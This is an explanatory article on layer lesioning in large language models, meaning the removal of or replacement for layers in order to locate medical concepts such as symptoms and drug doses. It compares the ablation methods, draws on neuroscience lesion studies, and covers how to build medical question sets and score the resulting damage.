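# Layer lesioning to locate medical concepts in large language models

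## What removing a layer can show about medical knowledge

Layer lesioning is a way to find out which parts of a large language model a particular ability depends on. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks called layers. A researcher removes one layer, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, asks it a question and compares the answer with the intact model's. Repeating this for each layer in turn gives a curve of damage against depth, which researchers use to try to infer where the model stores its knowledge. In medicine, the method is of interest partly for practical reasons, since someone who wants to correct the drug doses a model gives, or remove a bias about older patients, would like to know which layers to work on.

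In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) gave a model a prompt stating that a patient has lupus, an autoimmune disease, and asking which symptoms go with it. A competent answer mentions joint pain, fatigue and a rash across the cheeks. The researchers replaced one layer of the model with a step that does nothing, asked again, and had a second language model score how much worse the new answer was.

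When a layer is removed, the model's answer to a question about the symptoms of lupus may stay the same, remain fluent but list the wrong symptoms, or become gibberish. The fluent wrong answer is the interesting one, because a model that can no longer produce a sentence would fail to list the symptoms of any disease.

### What a layer does

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector, computes an update from it, and adds that update to the vector.

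The computation has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the position at the end of the question can receive something from the word "lupus" earlier on. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. If h(l) is the vector for one token as it enters layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. (In most models the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it, so m(l) depends on a(l).) After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. An answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes, and a lesioned model does without its missing layer in all of them.

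Research on how language models store knowledge gives reason to expect medical facts in the MLPs in particular. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier work that treats an MLP as a memory of keys and values. One weight matrix holds patterns to match against the incoming vector, and a second holds what the MLP adds to the residual stream when a pattern matches. On this view, attention mostly handles context. Lesioning a whole layer removes both its attention and its MLP, so the result cannot show whether the model lost a fact or the route by which the fact reached the answer.

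### Why a model still runs with a layer missing

It is not obvious that a model with a hole in it should work at all. The explanation lies in the addition. Writing the update out over all L layers gives

h(L) = h(0) + [a(0) + m(0)] + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L−1) + m(L−1)]

Llama3.3-70B, one of the models in the lupus experiment, has 80 layers, so its final vector is the starting vector plus 160 contributions, two from each layer. The simplest lesion, an identity lesion, sets h(k+1) = h(k) for the chosen layer k. This removes that layer's two contributions and leaves everything added earlier unchanged. The layers after k still receive a vector of the right size and roughly the right content.

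Removing layer k changes the vector that later layers receive, so their outputs change too. The damage a researcher measures therefore combines the loss of what layer k supplied with the errors later layers make on unfamiliar input.

Veit and colleagues (2016) found early evidence that the additive design matters when they showed that image-recognition networks with skip connections still work after a layer is deleted, while comparable networks without them do not. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on a transformer in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found that only the first layer was crucial; deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and also swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining,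 the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were less affected. The small effect of swapping suggests that neighbouring layers work with much the same kind of representation.

This robustness makes layer lesioning possible, since if removing any layer broke the whole model, the results would reveal nothing about medicine in particular. It also limits what the method can find. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weight matrices in the attention or MLP part of one layer at a time and checked the output for symptoms that clinicians look for in people with language loss. In models of about one billion parameters, they found the full range of symptoms they tested for. At seven billion, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and symptoms reappeared only when they damaged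 several layers at once. They tested language rather than medical recall, which may be more fragile. Still, anyone lesioning a 70-billion-parameter model one layer at a time should expect many of the layers to show little effect when removed.

### What counts as a medical concept

In practice, a concept is defined by the prompts used to test it. Marinescu and colleagues cover five concepts: patient age, symptoms, diseases, drugs and drug doses. In the lesion experiments, they use the disease prompt to ask for the most likely diagnosis for a 30-year-old woman with chronic cough, breathlessness and wheezing. They use the drug prompt to ask for the side effects of metformin, a diabetes medicine, and the dose prompt to ask for a safe and a lethal dose of amlodipine, which lowers blood pressure.

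Tests of the same concept can involve different kinds of information. The lesion prompt for age is "How long do people live around the world?", which requires a fact about populations. When the same researchers study age by looking at internal vectors, they use sentences such as "He is 20 years old", in which the prompt itself gives one person's age. A layer could matter for only one of these.

Even the metformin question needs several abilities. The model has to recognise the drug's name, work out that the question is about side effects, recall them, and list them. Damage to any of these abilities lowers the score.

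### The inference borrowed from brain research

The procedure comes from neurology, as Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a dead patient nicknamed "Tan", after the only sound he could make. *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates' parietal lobe*, a review of the anatomy, places the damage Broca found in the rear third of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. Broca concluded that speech depended on that region. A century later Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting new memories after surgeons had removed most of his hippocampus. They inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming such memories.

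Layer lesioning and brain lesion studies both infer that a function lost after damage depended on the damaged part. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, see this as the advantage of lesion studies over brain imaging. A scan can show that a region is active during a task, while a lesion can show that the region is necessary for it.

If damage to region X impairs ability Y, this shows only that damaging X is enough to impair Y. Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* that other damage may impair Y as well. Amnesia, for instance, can follow lesions outside the hippocampus. When damage to X leaves Y intact, the result is even harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues explain that when several regions support a function, patients with damage to one of them become counterexamples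 to the importance of the others, so a statistical analysis can miss a real dependence.

A layer lesion is a much better controlled experiment than a stroke. According to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* (2025), high-resolution scans have shown that the damage Broca described was larger and closer to the middle of the brain than he reported. Researchers also cannot test a patient's brain as it was before the injury, so earlier illness may explain part of a deficit. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls the approach quasi-experimental for this reason. A researcher who removes a layer from a language model knows exactly what is missing, can put it back, and can ask the intact model the same question.

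Even a clean lesion that shows a component is needed does not show that the component stores the concept. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on the chip inside an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. In simulation, they removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of a smaller group stopped only one game. The transistors in this group carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as the usual reasoning from lesions would suggest.

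The same mistake is easy to make with a "lupus layer". Roll and colleagues add that, in neural networks specifically, a lesion can put the model into states that never occurred in training. They therefore treat the result as a stress test of the model rather than a description of what the missing part normally does.

### Four things "stored in layer 20" can mean

Suppose a researcher writes that a model stores the symptoms of lupus in layer 20. The sentence has at least four readings:

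- The information is present there. Someone with access only to the vectors at layer 20 could work out the symptoms from them. For a transformer this is a weak claim, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers have added. Marinescu and colleagues could recover a person's age almost perfectly from the vectors at layer 3 of Llama3.3-70B, but the prompts had stated the age.
- The information is written there. The stream does not contain the link from lupus to joint pain when it enters layer 20, and it does when it leaves. This is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by storage.
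- The layer is needed there for the answer. Without layer 20, the model can no longer list the symptoms.
- The information can be changed there. Adjusting the weights of layer 20 makes the model give different symptoms. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of editing medical facts, compared four ranges of layers in each of several models and found that edits to LLaMA models worked best in layers 4–8.

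Lesioning a layer tests only whether that layer is needed. Testing the other interpretations requires other methods, such as training a classifier on the vectors, copying activations between prompts, or editing the weights.

None of the four readings guarantees the others. Layer 20 might be needed only because it moves information about lupus to the end of the question, without adding any medical fact itself. It might also write the symptoms into the residual stream and still not be needed, if layer 24 can supply them too. *Beyond Memorization* concludes from successful edits in layers 4–8 that medical knowledge sits mainly in the shallower layers, which is a larger claim than the edits support. Marinescu and colleagues use "stored", "learned" and "processed" more or less interchangeably for the layer ranges on their maps, which combine lesions with methods that test other readings.

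### Localised and distributed storage

For a lesion experiment, "localised" and "distributed" have to be predictions about damage. A useful quantity is the specific damage from removing layer l:

specific damage(l) = damage on medical questions(l) − damage on control questions(l)

The control questions are non-medical ones of similar form and difficulty. Subtracting their damage takes out the general harm, including the gibberish.

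Medical knowledge counts as localised if removing one particular layer, or any of a few neighbouring layers, causes large specific damage, and removing any other layer causes close to zero. It counts as distributed if removing a single layer never causes large specific damage but removing several together does, and the damage depends mainly on how many layers are removed and only slightly on which ones.

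The definition of distributed storage has a precedent in the work of the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who trained rats to find their way out of a maze, destroyed part of the cortex, and tested whether they still knew the route. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, a history of the experiment, describes 19 rats with injuries to 14–50% of the cortex, from which Lashley concluded that the function must be spread over the whole brain. He later stated the idea as a law of mass action. In the version quoted in *The Influence of "Background Theories"* (Liggieri, 2026), how fast an injured animal forms some habits depends on the extent of the injury and not on its position in the cortex. The equivalent test in a language model is to remove two, then four, then eight layers from different parts of the stack and see whether the number or the position predicts the loss.

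Lesioning one layer at a time cannot show whether every layer holds a small share of the medical knowledge or two or three particular layers can each supply the whole answer. In both cases, performance may change little whichever layer is removed. Only lesioning several layers together can distinguish the two. If the knowledge is redundant, removing the right two or three layers abolishes the answer, while removing the same number elsewhere has little effect. Mixed cases are also possible. Joutsa and colleagues note that the lesions that cause amnesia do not map onto any single brain region but do map onto a connected network, and a model could likewise rely on a handful of specific layers far apart in the stack.

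Whether knowledge looks localised or distributed also depends on the size of the piece removed. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues searched the MLP weights of several models for the units most similar to the word "CEO" and zeroed them. In OPT-6.7B, zeroing the 2% of units most similar to the word cut accuracy on naming companies' chief executives to about 7%, while accuracy on national capitals, the control task, stayed at 100%. Zeroing the same number of random units left accuracy on chief executives at about 87%. Because the damage was specific, this knowledge counts as localised, but the units came from layers throughout the model, with concentrations in the first and last layers and between layers 5 and 10. If a model also holds its knowledge of lupus in a small, specific set of units scattered over many layers, lesioning whole layers one by one could make that knowledge look distributed.

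## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

A researcher who lesions a layer has to choose which part of its contribution to remove from the residual stream and what, if anything, to replace it with. Two kinds of lesion can cause very different amounts of damage on the same model and questions, and lead to different conclusions about which parts of the model matter most.

To compare the options, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers per token and enters a layer as (4, 1). Attention adds (1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 2), so the intact layer outputs (5, 3).

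### Removing the whole layer

The identity lesion described earlier, h(l+1) = h(l), leaves out both additions, so in the example the next layer receives (4, 1). Marinescu and colleagues used this lesion on all five of their models. The lesion needs no tuning or second set of prompts, and it works on any question, including one with a long free-text answer.

Many papers call the same operation zero ablation, because it sets the layer's contribution, a(l) + m(l), to zero. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines layer removal this way for Mamba, a non-transformer model whose layers also add to a residual stream.

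Setting the layer's whole output to zero, instead of only its contribution, also erases the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers added to it. The next layer then receives (0, 0). If a researcher does this at every token, the later layers get the same input whether the question was about lupus or asthma. This mistake is easy to make in code because the function for a transformer layer usually returns the updated stream, not just the layer's contribution.

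A lesion can also be partial:

h(l+1) = h(l) + α[a(l) + m(l)]

Setting α = 1 leaves the layer intact, and α = 0 gives the identity lesion. *TAPIOCA* (2026) varied α for one of six layers whose joint removal had, unusually, raised a model's accuracy by 7.4 points. Accuracy changed almost monotonically with α, so the size of the layer's contribution mattered, not only its presence. In a medical study, intermediate values of α would show whether answers about drug doses start to fail after a slight reduction in that contribution or only when it is nearly gone.

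### Removing only the attention or only the MLP

The MLP-only lesion keeps what attention adds and drops what the MLP adds:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l)

This gives (5, 1). The attention-only lesion is

h(l+1) = h(l) + m\*(l)

where m\*(l) is what the MLP adds when attention has added nothing. It can differ from m(l), since without attention the MLP in the example receives (4, 1) where it would have received (5, 1). If it still adds (0, 2), the layer passes on (4, 3), but it may add something else.

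When lesioning only a layer's attention, a researcher can let the MLP recompute, which counts any effect attention has through the MLP. The researcher can also hold the MLP's addition at its value from the intact run, so that only attention's own addition is missing. An MLP-only lesion doesn't require this choice, because the MLP comes last in the layer.

Removing only a layer's MLP or only its attention helps separate where a fact is stored from how it reaches the answer. Suppose a model can still list the side effects of metformin after layer 20's attention is removed, but not after its MLP is removed. Then the layer probably isn't needed for moving that information between tokens. It might still store nothing about metformin, because the MLP could be converting information from earlier layers into a form that later layers can use. Testing the two parts separately takes twice as many lesions.

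### Putting an average in its place

Part of what a layer adds may be much the same on every prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates this constant part from the rest for attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Zeroing a head removes its average output and the part specific to the prompt, while mean ablation removes only the specific part. For a whole layer, the mean lesion is

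h(l+1) = h(l) + avg[a(l) + m(l)]

where the average runs over a reference set of prompts.

The argument for using the mean is that zero is arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean "slightly more principled" for similar reasons.

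The reference set affects what the lesion removes. An average over questions about many diseases removes what distinguishes lupus from asthma but keeps whatever the layer adds to every question, perhaps including a signal that the topic is medical. An average over general web text would remove that signal too.

An average can also be a vector that the layer never produces. Suppose the MLP in the example adds (0, 2) on half of the reference prompts and (2, 0) on the other half. A mean lesion replaces the MLP's output with the average, (1, 1), which gives (5, 1) + (1, 1) = (6, 2).

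The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter more in some models than in others. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five attention heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 40.6. Mean ablation lowered it by 36.3, but the standard deviations were about six, so the difference between the two methods is not clear.

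*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a wider comparison, on grammar. Zeroing small sets of units and replacing them with their mean caused damage that correlated at 0.988 or more in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The models with high correlations had average activations close to zero, which made the two lesions nearly the same. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. Two of the five models that Marinescu and colleagues lesioned belong to the Gemma family. The grammar result concerns individual units and may not carry over to whole layers, but it is a reason to repeat at least some identity lesions using mean ablation.

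The mean also has a practical drawback. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The researchers returned to zeroing, and treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely absent. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), by contrast, zeroing was so harsh that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance, possibly because removing an irrelevant component disrupted relevant ones further up.

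### Putting another prompt's contribution in its place

The resample lesion uses a contribution recorded while the model was processing a different prompt:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a′(l) + m′(l)

The replacement is always something the layer really produces, which is why McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, consider this probably the most principled option. Activation patching uses the same operation, and researchers also use it to locate information by restoring an answer instead of breaking it.

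In the toy example, resampling only the MLP from a prompt on which it adds (2, 0) gives (5, 1) + (2, 0) = (7, 1). Resampling it from a prompt on which it adds (0, 2) gives (5, 3), which is the intact output, so the lesion does no damage. A single replacement is therefore weak evidence of how much the MLP matters. McGrath and colleagues used 15 other prompts for each lesion and found that resampling worked as a removal on average, although single replacements varied widely. Resampling averages the damage over many replacements, whereas a mean lesion averages the replacements first and measures the damage once.

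The other prompt determines what the lesion tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Taking contributions from "The Louvre is in" tests which parts of the model deal with the landmark, while taking them from an Italian version of the original sentence tests which parts deal with the language. For the lupus question, a researcher could take the contribution from the same question about asthma to change only the disease, or from a question about how to treat lupus to change only what is asked about it.

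Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measured how much this matters. They worked with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and so 24 attention and MLP parts, and intervened on one part at a time at the last token of the prompt. Their measure of damage was

damage = average of (Y − Y_lesioned)² / (2 × variance of Y)

where Y is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. On factual questions, the first layer's MLP ranked only ninth of the 24 when they zeroed each part. Swapping in its output from another prompt did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it, and it came first in a ranking based on comparing the two. In one case, the model completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". After a swap from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th.

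They then varied what the two prompts had in common. Swapping the first MLP caused damage of 0.214 when the subject and relation both differed, 0.172 when only the subject was the same, and 0.081 when only the relation, such as "is a citizen of", was the same. The attention part of layer 9 showed the opposite pattern: using the same subject cut the damage from 0.067 to 0.014. So the first MLP mostly carried information about what kind of fact the prompt called for, and the later attention part carried information about the subject. Zeroing alone would have missed this difference. The first MLP's high rank doesn't mean it stores facts, however. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that this MLP strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.

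### Damage that is not lost knowledge

Some of the damage from a lesion occurs because later layers make errors on unfamiliar input. Engineers who delete layers to make models smaller have studied this problem closely. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) describes how the disturbance can spread through the later layers, and *Ghosted Layers* (2026) attributes a loss of performance to the mismatch between what the next layer receives and what it was trained to process.

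Part of the mismatch is in size. *Prune&Comp* (2025) found that every layer of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B enlarged the residual stream on average, so removing any of them left the stream too small. Layers in these models rescale the stream to a standard size before using it, so a uniform shortfall doesn't change what the next layer computes. But that layer then adds its usual output to a smaller stream, so the output makes up too large a share of the total.

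In the toy example, the intact output (5, 3) has length 5.8 and the lesioned output (4, 1) has length 4.1. Multiplying the lesioned output by 1.41 gives (5.7, 1.4), which has the right length but still lacks most of what the MLP added. A correction of this kind improved performance in *Prune&Comp*, and *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) found that rescaling each number in the vector separately made the pruned model better at predicting text. The scaling factors are the same for every prompt, so they cannot restore a fact about lupus, and any damage they repair was not lost knowledge. A medical lesion study could add the same correction to its identity lesions with little extra work.

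Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from a lesion into two parts. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component supplied about the prompt. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put it into a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage:

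h(l+1) = h(l) + c, with c chosen to minimise the average damage

Since c is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about any particular prompt. Any further damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the typical effect of zeroing was spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. As a benchmark, Li and Janson used a swap that changed only the names in the sentence. Rankings from zeroing correlated with the benchmark ranking at 0.590, compared with 0.825 for the mean, 0.828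 for resampling and 0.907 for the best constant.

Resampling therefore caused more damage than using the mean, even though its replacements are real outputs of the component. An output from another sentence carries specific wrong names, which mislead the rest of the model more than a vague average does. Guo and colleagues would count this harm as useful evidence, since it shows that the rest of the model uses what the component carries. Li and Janson count it as contamination, because they want to know how well the model could do without the component. Li and Janson's measure better fits the claim that a model needs layer 20 to list the symptoms of lupus.

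A natural replacement can also be inconsistent with the rest of the stream. If layer 20 adds information about asthma to a stream in which earlier layers have written lupus, the combination may be one that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention, including activation patching, push a model's internal vectors outside their normal range, which is harmful in some cases. According to the overview in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), estimates from patching also contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original vector and its replacement. This is a reason to use prompts that differ as little as possible, for example only in the name of one disease.

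A researcher has to fit the best constant separately for each layer by gradient descent, on prompts kept apart from the test questions. This fitting can't use the grade that a second language model gives to a free-text answer. Li and Janson instead minimised the difference between the lesioned and intact models' predictions, which would work for medical prompts too.

### One layer or several neighbouring ones

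A window lesion skips w layers in a row:

h(k+w) = h(k)

Lesioning a window of neighbouring layers can reveal a function that they carry out together, but any damage can be attributed only to the window as a whole. Lesioning a five-layer window centred on layer 20, for example, provides little information about layer 20 itself.

Adding up single-layer results is not a substitute for lesioning the layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared single-layer and multi-layer effects in GPT-2 XL using the reverse of a lesion, in which they corrupted the prompt and then restored the original MLP outputs. Restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. They suggest that neighbouring MLPs may jointly do something none of them can do alone, and that wide windows can exaggerate how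 concentrated a function is. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

Small effects may also result from the method. Li and Janson repeated this kind of experiment in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject of each prompt with their best constant instead of the random noise used in earlier work. Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone at the last token then recovered more than 8% of the lost probability of the correct answer, well above other layers. It therefore makes sense to try a gentler replacement before widening the window. Joint lesions are also the way to test for redundancy, but the layers lesioned for that test need not be adjacent.

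### Which tokens to lesion

A lesion can apply to every token in the prompt or only to some. For example, a researcher can skip layer 20 only at the tokens of "lupus" to test whether the layer's computation at the disease name affects the answer. Skipping it only at the last token of the question tests whether the layer helps form the answer there.

The layers with the strongest effects can differ between the subject tokens and the last token. In Li and Janson's experiment, with windows of nine attention layers at the tokens naming the subject, the strong effects were in layers 0–5 and 25–30. At the last token, a five-layer window covering layers 30–34 had the largest effect, recovering 42.6% of the lost probability. A lesion at all tokens would combine these effects, but it is still the right choice for a first pass because it requires no assumption about where in the prompt the layer acts.

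Resampling at chosen tokens requires prompts whose corresponding words fall at the same token positions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced activations separately for each layer and token position, so they had to use only three sentence templates in which the names fell at the same positions. Medical terms make this harder because a model may split "rheumatoid arthritis" into more tokens than "lupus". A researcher can choose disease names with the same number of tokens, or use the mean or identity lesion, neither of which requires a partner prompt.

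If the lesion stays in place while the model generates its answer, small errors build up, because the model reads its own earlier output. Suppose each new token has a 99% chance of being acceptable under the lesion, independently of the others. A 100-token answer then has a 37% chance of containing no bad token. Damage to a long answer can therefore reflect accumulated writing errors more than a failure to recall symptoms.

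One remedy is to score only the first token of the answer, using a prompt that makes this token informative, such as one that ends just before the name of a symptom. Another is to lesion the layer while the model reads the question and restore it after the model generates the first answer token. The layer then works normally for the rest of the answer, but later layers still use the damaged vectors they computed for the question. If the answer recovers, the layer probably mattered mainly for writing the answer. A fluent but wrong list of symptoms would suggest that the lesion impaired reading of the question or early recall.

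### Layers with many experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in the study by Marinescu and colleagues, is built this way. The layer's MLP contribution is a weighted sum over the selected experts:

m(l) = Σ g(i) E(i)

where E(i) is the output of expert i and g(i) is the weight from the router. An identity lesion removes the attention, the router and every expert. If a layer has 128 experts and uses four per token, the researcher has deleted 128, but each token loses the output of only four. Questions about lupus and about metformin may depend on different experts in the same layer, and the lesion would show the same damage for both.

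Lesioning one expert at a time would separate the experts' effects. The researcher then has to decide whether to set that expert's output to zero or let the router pick another expert. Letting the router pick tests whether another expert can take over the same function. A mean lesion is harder to justify here, because an average over many prompts blends the outputs of experts that may never run together. Removing a layer also changes the input to later routers, so they may select different experts. Fixing their selections to those of the intact run shows how much of the damage comes from this rerouting.

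Comparisons between models also need care, because removing one layer takes out a larger share of a model with fewer layers. One layer is 2.8% of the 36 layers in GPT-OSS-120B and 1.25% of the 80 in Llama3.3-70B.

The table matches common research questions to lesions.

| Question | Lesion to choose |
| --- | --- |
| Can the model answer at all without this layer? | Identity lesion at all tokens, with and without rescaling |
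| Does the answer depend on the layer's MLP or on its attention? | MLP-only and attention-only lesions, compared |
| Does the layer add something specific to this prompt? | Mean lesion, averaged over prompts of the same form |
| Does the layer carry the identity of the disease? | Resample lesion from the same question about other diseases |
| How much damage remains when the replacement misleads as little as possible? | Best constant |
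| Do neighbouring layers work together? | Window lesion, after single-layer lesions |
| Does the layer act where the prompt names the disease? | Lesion at those tokens only, compared with the last token |

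## Choosing the medical questions and scoring the damage

Whether a lesioned layer appears important for drug concepts can depend on which questions a researcher asks and how they score the answers. Suppose the concept is first-line treatment, the drug a doctor would normally try first. "What is the first-line drug for type 2 diabetes?" has a short standard answer, metformin, and a researcher can write similar questions about many other diseases.

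### Building the question set

A usable set of questions covers several facts per concept and several wordings per fact. Forty diseases with four wordings each give 160 prompts. The wordings should differ by more than a synonym, and might include a direct question, a sentence to complete ("The first-line drug for type 2 diabetes is"), a multiple-choice question and a short description of a patient.

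The precision of a measured accuracy depends mostly on the number of facts tested. If a model gets half of its questions right, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.08 with 40 independent questions and 0.025 with 400. Four wordings of one fact don't count as four independent questions, because a model that has lost the fact will probably fail all of them. Adding diseases therefore improves precision more than adding wordings.

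The questions also need checking before any lesion. For its medical editing benchmark, *Beyond Memorization* gave a model each question with a reference text and kept only the questions the model answered correctly. This catches many wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. The researcher then asks the intact model the remaining questions without the text and keeps those it gets right, since a lesion cannot remove a fact the model never had.

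Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the researcher asks each question four times with the options in different orders, and keeps it only if the model is right every time, a question the model guesses on independently each time has a 1 in 256 chance of being kept.

A drawback of this filter is that it keeps the facts the model recalls most reliably, which may be more robust to damage than the rest. Models also differ in which questions they answer correctly, so a comparison between them should use only the questions that all of them get right.

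### Why one prompt per concept is not enough

Suppose removing layer 20 spoils the answer to "A patient has lupus. What symptoms are associated with this disease?" The layer might matter for symptoms in general, only for lupus, for linking "this disease" to the previous sentence, or for writing lists. Marinescu and colleagues used a single lesion prompt per concept, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

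Asking about each disease in the same set of wordings separates the effect of the disease from the effect of the wording. For example, asking about lupus, asthma and gout in the same three wordings gives nine prompts. If the lesion damages only the answers to the three lupus prompts, the layer matters for lupus. If it damages the answers to one wording for all three diseases, the layer matters for that wording. If it damages all nine answers, the model could have lost either its knowledge of symptoms or its ability to answer questions at all, and control questions are needed to distinguish the two.

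The effect of removing part of a model can depend closely on the prompt. In an experiment in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They then searched for sets of attention heads whose removal made the answer resemble a particular type of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and found them in most cases. On other prompts, removing the same heads still damaged the model's language, but it produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. This is an extreme case, because the search had selected the heads for their effect on one prompt. But a researcher who chooses a layer for its effect on one lupus question is selecting in the same way.

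When researchers edit medical facts in a model, the measured accuracy also depends on the form of the question. With one editing method in Qwen2.5-7B, *Beyond Memorization* reports 50.0% accuracy on the edited questions and 19.3% on questions that applied the same facts to new clinical scenarios. On a second set of questions, accuracy was 47.8% on the edited questions and 56.5% on the new scenarios, so performance on one form was a poor guide to performance on the other.

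### Matching the control questions

"What is the capital of Australia?" is a reasonable control for "What is the first-line drug for type 2 diabetes?" because both ask for one name that goes with another and have a short answer. The medical and control sets should also match in number of options, answer length in tokens and mix of wordings.

Matching medical and control questions on difficulty is harder than matching them on other features, and it matters more. Suppose the intact model scores the right drug only 1 point above the highest-scoring wrong drug, but scores the right capital 5 points above the highest-scoring wrong city. A lesion that lowers both margins by 2 points makes the model get the drug wrong but not the capital. Measured by accuracy, the damage looks entirely medical, even though the lesion lowered both margins equally. A researcher can avoid this by pairing each medical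 question with a control on which the intact model has a similar margin.

Symptom questions are a useful control for drug questions, because comparing the scores can show whether a layer matters for drugs in particular or for medicine generally. Another useful control puts the answer in the prompt: "The first-line drug for type 2 diabetes is metformin. What is the first-line drug for type 2 diabetes?" If a model fails this question, it has a problem with reading or answering, so its failure on the ordinary version is not evidence that it lost the fact.

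Damage outside the target can be large. After the edits to Qwen2.5-7B that reached 50.0%, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 56.0% on off-topic questions, without which the harm would have gone unnoticed.

### Five ways to score the damage

The table compares five scores. The first four need a known right answer, while a judge model can rate an answer of any length.

| Score | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
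| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on multiple choice | Right answers turning wrong | Knowledge that is weaker but still produces the right choice | One short run per question; someone must write plausible wrong options |
| Share of formerly correct answers lost | Which particular facts fail | Wrong answers turning right | The same runs, with a record of every answer |
| Log-probability of the right answer | Weakening before the answer changes | Whether the probability moved to a wrong fact or to another phrasing | One run per question, with no wrong options needed |
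| Logit difference between two answers | Loss of preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one | A shift to some third answer | One run per question; someone must choose the wrong answer carefully |
| Judge model's score from 1 to 10 | Any visible change in a long answer | The difference between broken text and wrong facts | A full answer and a judge call for each prompt, plus checks by experts |

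Accuracy needs a correction for guessing. If g is the accuracy of pure guessing, then

normalised damage = (accuracy intact − accuracy lesioned) / (accuracy intact − g)

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the normalised damage is 0.30 / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.55. This is the fraction of its known answers that the model has lost, assuming it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k falls from 0.73 to 0.33, a loss of 55%. Dividing 0.30 by 0.80 would give only 38%.

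The correction assumes that a damaged model guesses evenly among the options. A model that always picks option A will also score 0.25 if the right answer appears equally often in each position. If the model stops producing an option letter, accuracy can fall below 0.25 and normalised damage can rise above 1, which is a sign of general breakdown.

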